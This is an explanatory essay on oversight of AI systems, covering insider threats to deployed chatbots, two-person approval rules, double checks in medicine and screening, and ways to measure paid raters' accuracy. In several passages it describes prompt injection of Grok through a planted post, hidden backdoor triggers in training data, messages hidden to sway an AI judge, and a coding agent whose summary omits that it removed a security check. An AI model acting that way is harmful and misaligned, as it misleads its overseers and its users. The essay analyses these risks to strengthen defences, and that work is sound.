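Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes the controls that the company introduced when its models became more capable of helping people build weapons. There are more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at preventing theft of the model's weights. Access to the weights requires authorisation from two parties. Anthropic also tightened its procedures for approving changes and adopted binary allowlisting, under which employees' computers run only programs on an approved list. The accompanying report also describes limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network. If the weights took up one terabyte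 and the limit were one megabyte per second (both assumed figures), copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give someone time to notice.

Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, roughly meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Two-party authorisation should still hinder these insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

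OpenAI also said in 2024 that it required approval from more than one person before granting access to storage that held sensitive weights. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) names insiders among the threats it plans for. Its list of security measures includes encrypted weights, monitoring and role-based access, which gives employees only the permissions their jobs require. The list does not mention approval by a second person. Role-based access reduces how many people can make a change, but each of them can still act alone. In the same framework, xAI counts system prompts among its safeguards against harmful requests, so an unreviewed edit to a prompt could disable a safeguard as well as change Grok's opinions.

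Much of what the companies publish on security is about theft. An employee who wants to change a chatbot's behaviour doesn't need to steal anything and may never touch the weights.

### Who could change a chatbot alone?

The table lists the employees of an imaginary company who could each change the behaviour of its deployed chatbot without a colleague noticing first. The headcounts are assumptions, and nobody appears in two rows.

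| Who | People | What one of them could do | What removes them from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edit the system prompt | 30 | Add an instruction, as in February 2025 | The server requires a second person's approval |
| Engineers who maintain the code that assembles the prompt | 25 | Pull in other text, as in July 2025 | The same approval, plus an automatic check that the final prompt matches the approved text |
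| Administrators of the code server | 4 | Switch off the approval rule, make a change and switch it back on | A second administrator must approve changes to the rule |
| Staff who run the build server | 3 | Ship a program that differs from the reviewed code | A separate team rebuilds the program and compares the results |
| On-call engineers | 12 | Edit the live system directly | Live machines run only signed programs, and emergency access takes two people |
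| Staff who can replace the weights | 6 | Swap in a different model | Joint authorisation, plus a check that the file is the approved one |
| Staff who choose training data | 15 | Plant a hidden behaviour | Nothing fully does |
| Executives | 2 | Order both the author and the reviewer to make a change | Nothing inside the company |

Without controls, 97 people are in the trusted base. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a seriously harmful change, through malice or by mistake, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 9%. If the controls work perfectly, 17 people remain and the chance falls to 1.7%, leaving aside harm done by two people together.

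The controls depend on one another. Requiring approval for prompt edits achieves little while an administrator can switch the requirement off or an on-call engineer can edit the live system. The assumption that nobody appears twice is also optimistic. At a real company, the same engineer may write prompts, maintain code and take a turn on call, and could still make changes through two of those routes if the third were closed.

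Training data is harder to control because a second person can read every example and still not see what the model will learn from them. Having different people write the guidelines, rate outputs and test the trained model helps, but a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase could get past all of them.

Review is also weaker when authors choose their own reviewers. Suppose one engineer in ten approves changes without reading them. A dishonest author will choose one of these engineers, and an honest author in a hurry may do the same. If the server assigns reviewers at random, a bad change goes to a careless reviewer only one time in ten.

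The two-person rule needs an exception for emergencies. Grok's offensive posts in July required a quick response, and making an engineer get a colleague's approval before switching the bot off would have prolonged the incident. It is sensible to let any one authorised person stop the system or return it to the last approved version, and to require two people for anything new. A lone saboteur could then use the exception only to take the chatbot offline or bring back an old fault.

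Some people outside the company belong on the list as well. In February 2025 Willison described an experiment by Fabian Stelzer, who posted instructions on X next to an invented phrase. When a user's question contained the phrase, Grok searched X, found the post and followed the instructions, writing a haiku praising a product called Glif. Rules about which employees must approve a change would not prevent this, because no employee changed anything.

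### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Klein and colleagues could formally verify seL4 because they had a specification to compare it with. Nobody has specified a sound release decision, or a fair answer to a political question, precisely enough to check a person against it. The nearest equivalent is the guidelines that companies give to raters, and the summarising experiment of 2019 showed how much those can leave out. A company can review an overseer's record, but this is closer to testing than to proof. A proof about a kernel also stays valid until somebody changes the kernel or the hardware under it, while a person who has passed every check can still take a bribe months later.

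Wheeler's test doesn't carry over to people very well either. It works because two untampered compilers must end up with identical output, so any difference is a warning. Two honest reviewers often disagree about whether an answer is biased or a model is ready, so their disagreement is weak evidence that either is corrupt. If they agree, they may share an assumption.

Exact comparisons carry over best from the software approach. A machine can check, without any judgement, whether the prompt in use is the one that two people approved, whether the published copy matches it and whether the weights file is the right one. If xAI had run the first check on the version of Grok that replied to posts in July, and had counted only the published prompt as approved, the check would have caught the deprecated instructions before they reached anyone.

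For decisions that do take judgement, a company might want to replace an unreliable person with an AI judge, a model that reads a proposed change and approves or rejects it. A model doesn't accept bribes or get tired. But it has its own weights, system prompt and training data, and anyone who can alter one of these without anyone else's help can influence every approval. The company therefore removes one reviewer from its trusted base but adds roughly everything in the table above. The author of a change might also hide a message to the judge in it, much as Stelzer planted instructions for Grok. And if the judge comes from the same model family as the system it is judging, the two may well share faults, as Thompson's compiler and its copies did.

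Adding the judge as a second approver is much safer than replacing the person with it. If a change needs approval from both, a faulty judge can block good changes but can't push a bad one through by itself. This protection lasts only as long as the person keeps reading the changes, and someone who has watched the judge get a thousand decisions right may start to approve whatever it approves.

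## Two people who must judge: biometric matches, medicines and mammograms

A launch officer checks whether two codes match, and a server can check whether a program is the version that two engineers approved. Other two-person rules require judgment. The European Union's AI Act, for example, will require two people to decide whether an AI system has identified the right person. Hospitals have had such rules for decades, and researchers have measured how much the second person adds.

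### Confirming a biometric match

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fifth paragraph adds a stricter duty for remote biometric identification systems. These identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing faces or other bodily features with a database. The duty does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

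According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, part of which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator.

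The requirement has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are exempt if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a government that relied heavily on the exception would remove the second person where mistakes do most harm.

Nobody has to follow the rule yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a system already in use before December 2027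 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but it doesn't forbid the second from seeing the first's verdict. Both also start from the same match suggested by the system. A face-recognition system searches its database for the faces that most resemble the one in the picture, so its wrong matches tend to be lookalikes. Two people who compare the photographs are then likely to make the same mistake.

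### Nurses checking medicines

Giving a medicine is more like launching a missile than comparing faces, because there is something to check against. The prescription states the drug, the dose and the patient. In an independent double check, the second nurse works everything out without help from the first, including any dose calculation. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking the second nurse to confirm it.

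In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but only 36 of the checks, 1% of the required number, were independent, and the rest were primed.

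The required checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there could be a moderate benefit or none. The study also had so few independent checks that it is hard to conclude anything about them.

For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a check, and they did so about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a check, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses asked when they had a real doubt, and their colleagues then looked properly. But since the nurses chose which doses to check, the difference could also be because more careful nurses asked more often.

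The checks were expensive. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work for every thousand doses.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, helps explain why independent checks are so rare. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and primed checking had become the practical way to get both signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and many thought a full check unnecessary for a familiar drug. One asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had been right for the last three shifts. She would usually have been correct. The crews at Minot also relied on something that was usually true when they skipped their checks.

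Trials in simulated wards give a better idea of what a second nurse contributes. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one. A newer trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), found that independent checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than single checks. They helped experienced nurses detect errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. Independence therefore isn't enough if the checkers lack the experience to recognise errors.

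### Two radiologists and an arbiter

Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, have to judge whether a faint shadow might be a tumour. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany and many other countries the two work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may then settle the difficult cases.

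The arbiter is there because both simple ways of combining two opinions work badly. Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that each radiologist detects 75% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women, with independent errors. A single reader would call back about 40 healthy women for further tests. If either of two readers could call a woman back, they would detect 94% of cancers but call back about 78 healthy women. If both had to agree, only about two healthy women would be called back, but the readers would miss 44% of cancers. They would disagree about roughly 78 of the 1,000 women, so an arbiter can review only those cases.

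In practice the gain is smaller than in the example above, where a second reader finds a quarter more cancers before arbitration. Taylor and Potts, who reviewed the evidence in 2008, estimated that double reading with arbitration detected 2% to 15% more cancers than single reading and called back slightly fewer women. Part of the shortfall may come from arbiters who dismiss real cancers. Much of it probably comes from both readers missing the same cancers, because a tumour hidden behind dense tissue is hard for anyone to see.

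### When AI replaces much of the second reading

Radiologists are scarce, so several countries have tried using AI for some of this work. The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

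Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

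| Measure | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced reading work by 44%, with radiologists making about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two. The university also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly met that test. The evidence that it detected more cancers is stronger.

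So for most women in the trial, AI support was at least as useful as a second radiologist. One likely reason is that the AI makes somewhat different mistakes from a radiologist, while a second radiologist makes many of the same ones. But the AI both marked the images and chose which examinations would be read twice, and the trial's results don't show how much each contributed.

The second change means that only one radiologist reads the mammograms of some women with cancer. In a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the software, the version MASAI used gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 12.9%. A newer version reduced that share to 6.5%. Hospitals can make this comparison because biopsies and years of follow-up show which women had cancer. A company that uses AI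 to decide which of its own safety decisions need a second opinion may never find out which ones it should have checked.

### When the suggestion comes first

AI support can also make people worse at their jobs. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

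This is consistent with MASAI. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions in nearly a third of the later cases to see how people would respond, whereas MASAI measured the combined effect of a real system's good and bad advice. A hospital can gain from AI overall even though radiologists defer to it too much. But Dratsch's experiment suggests that two radiologists who see the same wrong suggestion will often both accept it.

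In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem using a task closer to rating AI outputs. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models make.

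The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and whether participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, presumably because accepting one was less work. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the participants' characteristics. People with a more favourable view of AI tended to miss more errors, although Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for fewer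 than half of the participants.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for a valid figure, they caught only 31%.

Beck and colleagues tested people working alone, but one can estimate what a second reviewer would add. If two reviewers worked independently and either could reject a figure, the share of spelling errors missed would fall from 18% to about 3%. The share of errors about the rules missed would fall only from 69% to 48%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people who have misunderstood the same rule will make the same mistakes.

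Voting can even reduce accuracy. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure given with one table, because checking it required specialised knowledge of emissions accounting. A majority of three independent participants would have accepted it about 11% of the time.

The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of this was due to the AI's influence and how much to the difficulty of the task. But Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors are more systematic when people start from a machine's suggestion and more random when they work unaided. They warn that when reviewers start from suggestions, agreement between them may overstate the quality of their work.

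### Why judging is harder to double than authorising

Two people who disagree about a face or a mammogram have nothing at hand to settle the question when they must decide, unlike a launch crew, which can check an order against a sealed code. Frequent disagreements are tiresome, which gives the second person a reason to go along with the first.

It is even easier to go along with a verdict one has already heard. Most of the nurses' checks were primed, even though the nurses had a prescription to compare against. When the second person has nothing to compare against, the first person's opinion may be the most convenient standard available.

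AI makes this worse because it can supply an explanation as well as an answer. Suppose a model flags a transaction as fraudulent and writes a paragraph giving its reasons. If two reviewers read that paragraph first, it directs both of them to the same evidence. If the model overlooked something, the explanation will omit it, and both reviewers may therefore miss it, even if they never speak to each other. In the earlier formula for correlated raters, the shared explanation raises the correlation between their errors.

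Reviewers who share a task may also shirk, as Sagan expected of extra guards. Psychologists call this social loafing, and a summary of the 2026 nursing trial lists it among the weaknesses of independent double checks. Suppose that one reviewer working alone misses 10% of serious problems. If two reviewers' errors are independent, each would have to miss about 32% before the pair did worse than the one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, that threshold falls to 25%, and at 0.5 it falls to 17%. The more correlated the errors are, the less loafing it takes to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer.

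Comparing a code takes little time, but a proper second reading of a mammogram takes about as long as the first. Organisations that are short of staff will be tempted to shorten the second check, most easily by having the second person start from the first person's conclusion. This is roughly what happened with the nurses. An organisation can then record two signatures for every decision while getting little more than one person's judgement.

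### Restoring some of the benefit

Better procedures can correct some of these faults in how organisations run double checks. The simplest improvement is to hide the first verdict until the second person has recorded their own. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, an AI system acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. If its score was high enough, the examination went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading outperformed the conventional method. Some of the gain must have come from adding a third reader, so the study doesn't isolate the value of hiding the AI's results from the radiologists.

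A second improvement is to give the two people different information. For a biometric match, one person could compare the photographs while the other, without seeing them, checks whether the suspect could have been in that place at that time. A lookalike would probably mislead the first person but not the second. Article 14(5) as written doesn't require any of this, and an organisation could apparently comply by having two people look at the same photographs.

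It also helps to separate finding errors from fixing them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether an AI's answers are correct and another fix the ones the first group rejects, so that nobody saves effort by accepting a wrong answer. When two people disagree, someone with the time and expertise to settle the question should look at the case afresh.

These measures are worth having, but readers who can't see each other's results can still share the same training and blind spots. If both make the same mistake, an arbiter never sees the case unless something else flags it, as the AI was meant to do in ScreenTrustCAD. This is a good argument for making one reviewer as different as possible from the others.

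### Reviewing a large code change written by an agent

Suppose an AI agent, a system that can write and edit software largely by itself, proposes a 4,000-line change to an online shop's payment system. In its summary, the agent correctly states that refunds will be faster and all the tests pass. But it also removed a check that stopped customers from claiming refunds on other people's orders, and none of the tests covers this.

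Two engineers must approve the change, but the shop's server can't tell whether either of them has understood it.

We assume that an engineer can read 400 lines an hour, so a full review takes ten hours, and that one reviewer working alone misses a flaw like this 40% of the time. The value of a second reviewer depends on the share of the first reviewer's missed flaws that they catch. We assume this is 5% if they skim the change after seeing the first approval, 30% if they read everything but start from the agent's summary, and 55% if they work blind, from the original request instead of the summary.

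| Arrangement | Hours | Chance that the flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 40% |
| Second reviewer skims for an hour | 11 | 38% |
| Second reviewer reads everything, starting from the summary | 20 | 28% |
| Second reviewer reads everything blind | 20 | 18% |
| Second reviewer reads only the riskiest 600 lines blind | 11.5 | 22% |

The last row uses MASAI's idea of saving the second reading for the riskiest cases. It assumes that 80% of serious flaws are in those 600 lines, which might cover permissions, payments and data deletion. On these figures, this approach takes less work and is safer than having two people who can see the agent's summary read the whole change.

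The result depends on choosing the right lines. If those lines contained only 40% of serious flaws, the chance of missing one would rise to 31%, and the full review with the summary would be safer. The agent should not choose them, since it may not realise it has done anything risky, and a dishonest agent could steer the second reviewer away from the flaw. A fixed list of sensitive files is a better starting point. The company could add randomly chosen sections so that nobody can be sure which parts will get only one reading.

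When reviewers disagree about software, they can often run it to check, which they can't do with a mammogram. If one engineer suspects that customers can now claim other people's refunds, a third can try it on a test copy of the shop and find out within minutes. The second reviewer might therefore help most by writing a few tests from the original request before reading any of the agent's code. Both reviewers can then check the change against something the agent didn't write.

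## Checking paid raters with test items and repeated labels

Managers check paid raters by mixing in items whose answers they already know, called gold items, and counting how many each rater gets right. They also give the same item to several raters and calculate how often the raters agree. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of judgements can't pay someone to reread them all carefully, so it has to rely on these cheaper checks.

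### How many amateurs match an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether untrained people could replace experts. The researchers hired anonymous workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and collected ten labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already labelled.

In one task, workers scored 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. A single worker's scores matched the experts' less well than another expert's did, but on average four workers together did as well as one expert. The number depended on the question. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert. All 7,000 labels cost two dollars. (The bar was not very high. Each expert's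 scores had an average correlation of only 0.58 with those of the other experts.)

These counts assume that each label comes from a different person. Mechanical Turk guarantees only that the labels come from different accounts, and Snow and colleagues note that someone could break the rules by using several accounts. All the labels from a panel of three might then come from one person.

### Another label or another item?

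Money spent on a second label for an item could instead buy a label for a new item. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared these two uses on twelve standard datasets, using simulated raters who gave the wrong label with a fixed probability.

On a dataset about mushrooms, with raters who were right 60% of the time and 100 items already labelled, relabelling those items produced a better model than labelling new ones. With raters who were right 80% of the time and only 50 items labelled, labelling new items worked better. So relabelling is worthwhile when raters are often wrong and the model has seen enough examples that more would add little. It is also worthwhile when items are expensive. When obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it, and raters were right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five labels per item beat single labels on eleven of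 twelve datasets and tied on the other.

Raters may often be wrong about which of two AI answers is better, which is a reason to collect several labels for the same pair. But the model can write new pairs at very little cost, which is a reason to spend those labels on new pairs instead.

Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling the items on which raters disagree did worse in the long run than relabelling everything in turn. It wastes money on a few contested items and never returns to those on which the first raters agreed on the wrong answer. Such items are common when raters are poor. If three raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right only 77% of the time, assuming both answers are equally common. A better rule combined an estimate of the chance that the majority was wrong with a trained model's uncertainty about the item. With this rule,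 models averaged 79.5% accuracy, against 73.7% when relabelling everything in turn.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Suppose three raters are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 91% of the time, so the manager would do better to use only the best rater's labels, but that requires knowing which rater is most accurate.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

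Many teams judge their raters by how often they agree, which requires no answer key. Two raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so statisticians usually correct for this. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which two raters agree. C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

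Suppose two raters check 100 AI answers, 50 of which are flawed. Twenty of the flawed answers cite sources that don't exist, and neither rater looks up sources.

| Answers | Truth | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 25 | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| 20 | Flawed, with invented sources | Sound | Sound |
| 5 | Flawed | Flawed | Sound |

Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers, 50 of which are flawed, and agree on 95. The first rater calls 30% of the answers flawed and the second 25%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.875. Most teams would be very pleased with that score, yet the first rater missed 20 of the 50 flawed answers and the second missed 25.

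Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, list several such defects. Two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a perfect kappa. Good raters can also have a low kappa if nearly all the items deserve the same label. For example, if 95% of answers are sound and two raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, their kappa is only about 0.25.

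With strong enough assumptions, one can estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement alone. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, show how to do this when all raters are equally accurate and their errors are independent given the true label. In the simplest case, with two equally common labels, two raters who are each right with probability p agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. If they agree on 68% of items, each is right on 80%.

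If raters share mistakes, the same formula overestimates their accuracy. In the earlier example, raters were right 80% of the time but all fell for a trap on one item in ten. They would agree on about 82% of items, so the formula would put their accuracy at 90%.

Another problem is that teams often measure agreement only on an initial sample. In the usual practice that Passonneau and Carpenter described in 2014, two or more people label a sample, the team revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough, and then one person labels each remaining item, with no second label to check it against. They also noted that little attention had gone to whether the sample was representative.

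### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were working on medical records, where several doctors might take a history from the same patient and record different answers.

In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability that the rater will assign each possible label, given the true one. A harsh but careful rater might call 98% of flawed answers flawed, but also call 30% of sound answers flawed. The model also includes the prevalence of each label, which is the share of items it truly applies to.

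If we knew the error tables and prevalences, we could work out how likely each true label was from the raters' answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

(prevalence of k) × (probability that rater 1 gives their answer when the truth is k) × (the same for rater 2) × …

and so on for everyone who labelled the item. If we knew the true labels instead, we could fill in the error tables by counting. We know neither, so the method starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

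1. Treat the current estimates of the true labels as correct, and use them to calculate the prevalences and every rater's error table.
2. Treat those tables and prevalences as correct, and use them to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.

One repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this procedure "slow but sure". It is now routine. The data-labelling company Toloka offers software for combining workers' answers, and its *DawidSkene* documentation describes the same two steps.

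### One round by hand

Ana, Ben and Carl each labelled six AI answers as flawed (F) or sound (S). The last column gives the result of the calculation below.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Carl | Majority | Probability that it is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | 89% |
| 2 | F | F | S | F | 89% |
| 3 | F | F | S | F | 89% |
| 4 | S | S | S | S | 8% |
| 5 | S | S | F | S | 8% |
| 6 | F | S | S | S | 33% |

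The majority calls three answers flawed and three sound, so each label starts with a prevalence of one half. For the error tables, we count how each rater labelled each group. With so few items, raw counts would give some probabilities of 0 or 1, so we add one imaginary "flawed" label and one imaginary "sound" label to each rater's counts for each group. Ana called all three of the "flawed" answers flawed, which becomes 4 out of 5, or 80%. She called one of the three "sound" answers flawed, which becomes 2 out of 5, or 40%.

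| Rater | Says "flawed" when the answer is flawed | Says "flawed" when it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 40% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% |
| Carl | 40% | 40% |

Ana called answer 6 flawed, and the others called it sound. If it is flawed, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.048. If it is sound, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096. The second product is twice the first, so the probability that the answer is sound is 67%.

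Carl calls 40% of answers flawed whether or not they are, so his vote doesn't affect the result. Answer 2, where he dissents, therefore gets the same result as answer 1, where all three agree. A majority vote would have weighted him and Ben equally.

In the next round, we recalculate the tables with answer 6 counted as one-third flawed and two-thirds sound, and its probability moves close to 50%. Estimates that swing this much are useless. They swing because six items are far too few, so a real project needs many more labels from each rater.

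The model can also favour a label that most raters didn't choose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two raters choose one label and a third chooses another, but the majority's label has only an 11% chance of being right, because the other label is four times as common and the dissenter is the most accurate of the three. Passonneau and Carpenter also applied the model to the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 online workers labelling each sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' work. But this confidence is the model's own estimate and depends on its assumptions.

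The most important assumption is that raters err independently given the true label. If Ana misjudges a flawed answer, that must not make Ben more likely to misjudge it too. If both overlook invented sources, the method counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate, gives them more weight and overstates the certainty of its results. A third rater who does look the sources up will seem unreliable because she keeps disagreeing with them. Dishonest raters can exploit the same weakness. One rater who always lies does little harm, since the method can reverse her answers, but Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters lie, it cannot distinguish them from the honest ones.

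### Writing, hiding and counting gold items

Gold items avoid this circularity because their correct answers come from outside the group of raters, usually from an expert or the person who wrote the guidelines. Comparing each rater's answers with these can fill in the error tables directly. Snow and colleagues did this and weighted each worker's vote by their record on gold items. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on one task and 3.4% on another.

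In the simplest version, each rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. For the panel whose raters were right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the weights are 0.6, 1.4 and 2.9. The best rater outweighs the other two combined, so the panel always follows that rater and is right 95% of the time instead of 91%.

Gold items work only if raters can't recognise them, so they should come from the same source as ordinary work, look the same on screen and appear at unpredictable times. They should also be as difficult as ordinary work. If they are all clear-cut cases, chosen because experts can agree on them, a rater can score well while getting every subtle case wrong. Some gold items must be sound outputs, or a rater who calls everything flawed will get full marks.

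A short test is easy to pass by luck. A rater who labels 70% of items correctly has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten gold items right. The table shows how often raters of different accuracy would reach a pass mark of 90%.

| Gold items | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 38% | 91% |
| 20 | 4% | 21% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 96% |

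Fifty gold items separate good raters from bad ones fairly well, but they take time to accumulate. If one item in twenty is gold, a rater has to label 1,000 items to see fifty, and the other 950 labels may be in the training data before anyone knows whether to trust them. Managers can keep new raters' labels out of the training data until those raters have labeled enough gold items, or use more gold items at the start and fewer later.

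Gold items also leak. Experts are expensive, so managers reuse items, and raters who see one twice may remember it. Colleagues can also warn each other about them, much as the missile officers at Malmstrom shared test answers. If a rater who is right 70% of the time recognises 40% of the gold items and answers those correctly, their measured accuracy rises to 82%, and their chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 gold items right rises from 4% to 27%. A dishonest rater who can recognise every gold item gains even more, because they can answer those honestly and corrupt any of the others. Managers can limit this by retiring items regularly and by watching for any that raters suddenly start getting right.

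### Test images in airport screening

Airport screening is one of the longest-running uses of gold items, dating from around the end of the 1990s. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray image of a passenger's bag while a screener is watching. If the screener reports the object, the software immediately reveals that it was a test and removes it so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener misses it, the software immediately reveals the miss. Managers get a running record of what each screener misses.

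The test images may also keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

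Psychologists disagree about how far the laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that many of the misses came from answering too quickly, and that people caught them when they could correct their last response. Wolfe and colleagues found in the same year that the effect was hard to eliminate, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced it.

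Raters who look for dangerous AI outputs face the same problem if such outputs are rare. A qualifying exam in which half of the examples are dangerous will then overstate how well they do at work. Going by Wolfe's figures, someone who missed 7% of the dangerous examples in the exam might miss 30% at work. A second rater would not be an independent safeguard, since both would expect to find nothing. Gold items scattered through ordinary work give a fairer measure. But if 2% of items are planted dangers and 0.1% are real ones, about twenty out of every twenty-one dangers a rater finds are tests, and the rater may begin to treat them all as drills.

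### Planting errors in translations and code

For long outputs, a manager can plant a mistake in the work instead of writing a complete answer key. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues did this at Google with professional translators who check machine translations. The translators marked each error and its severity. Then the same translator or another one reviewed the marks and could delete, change or add to them.

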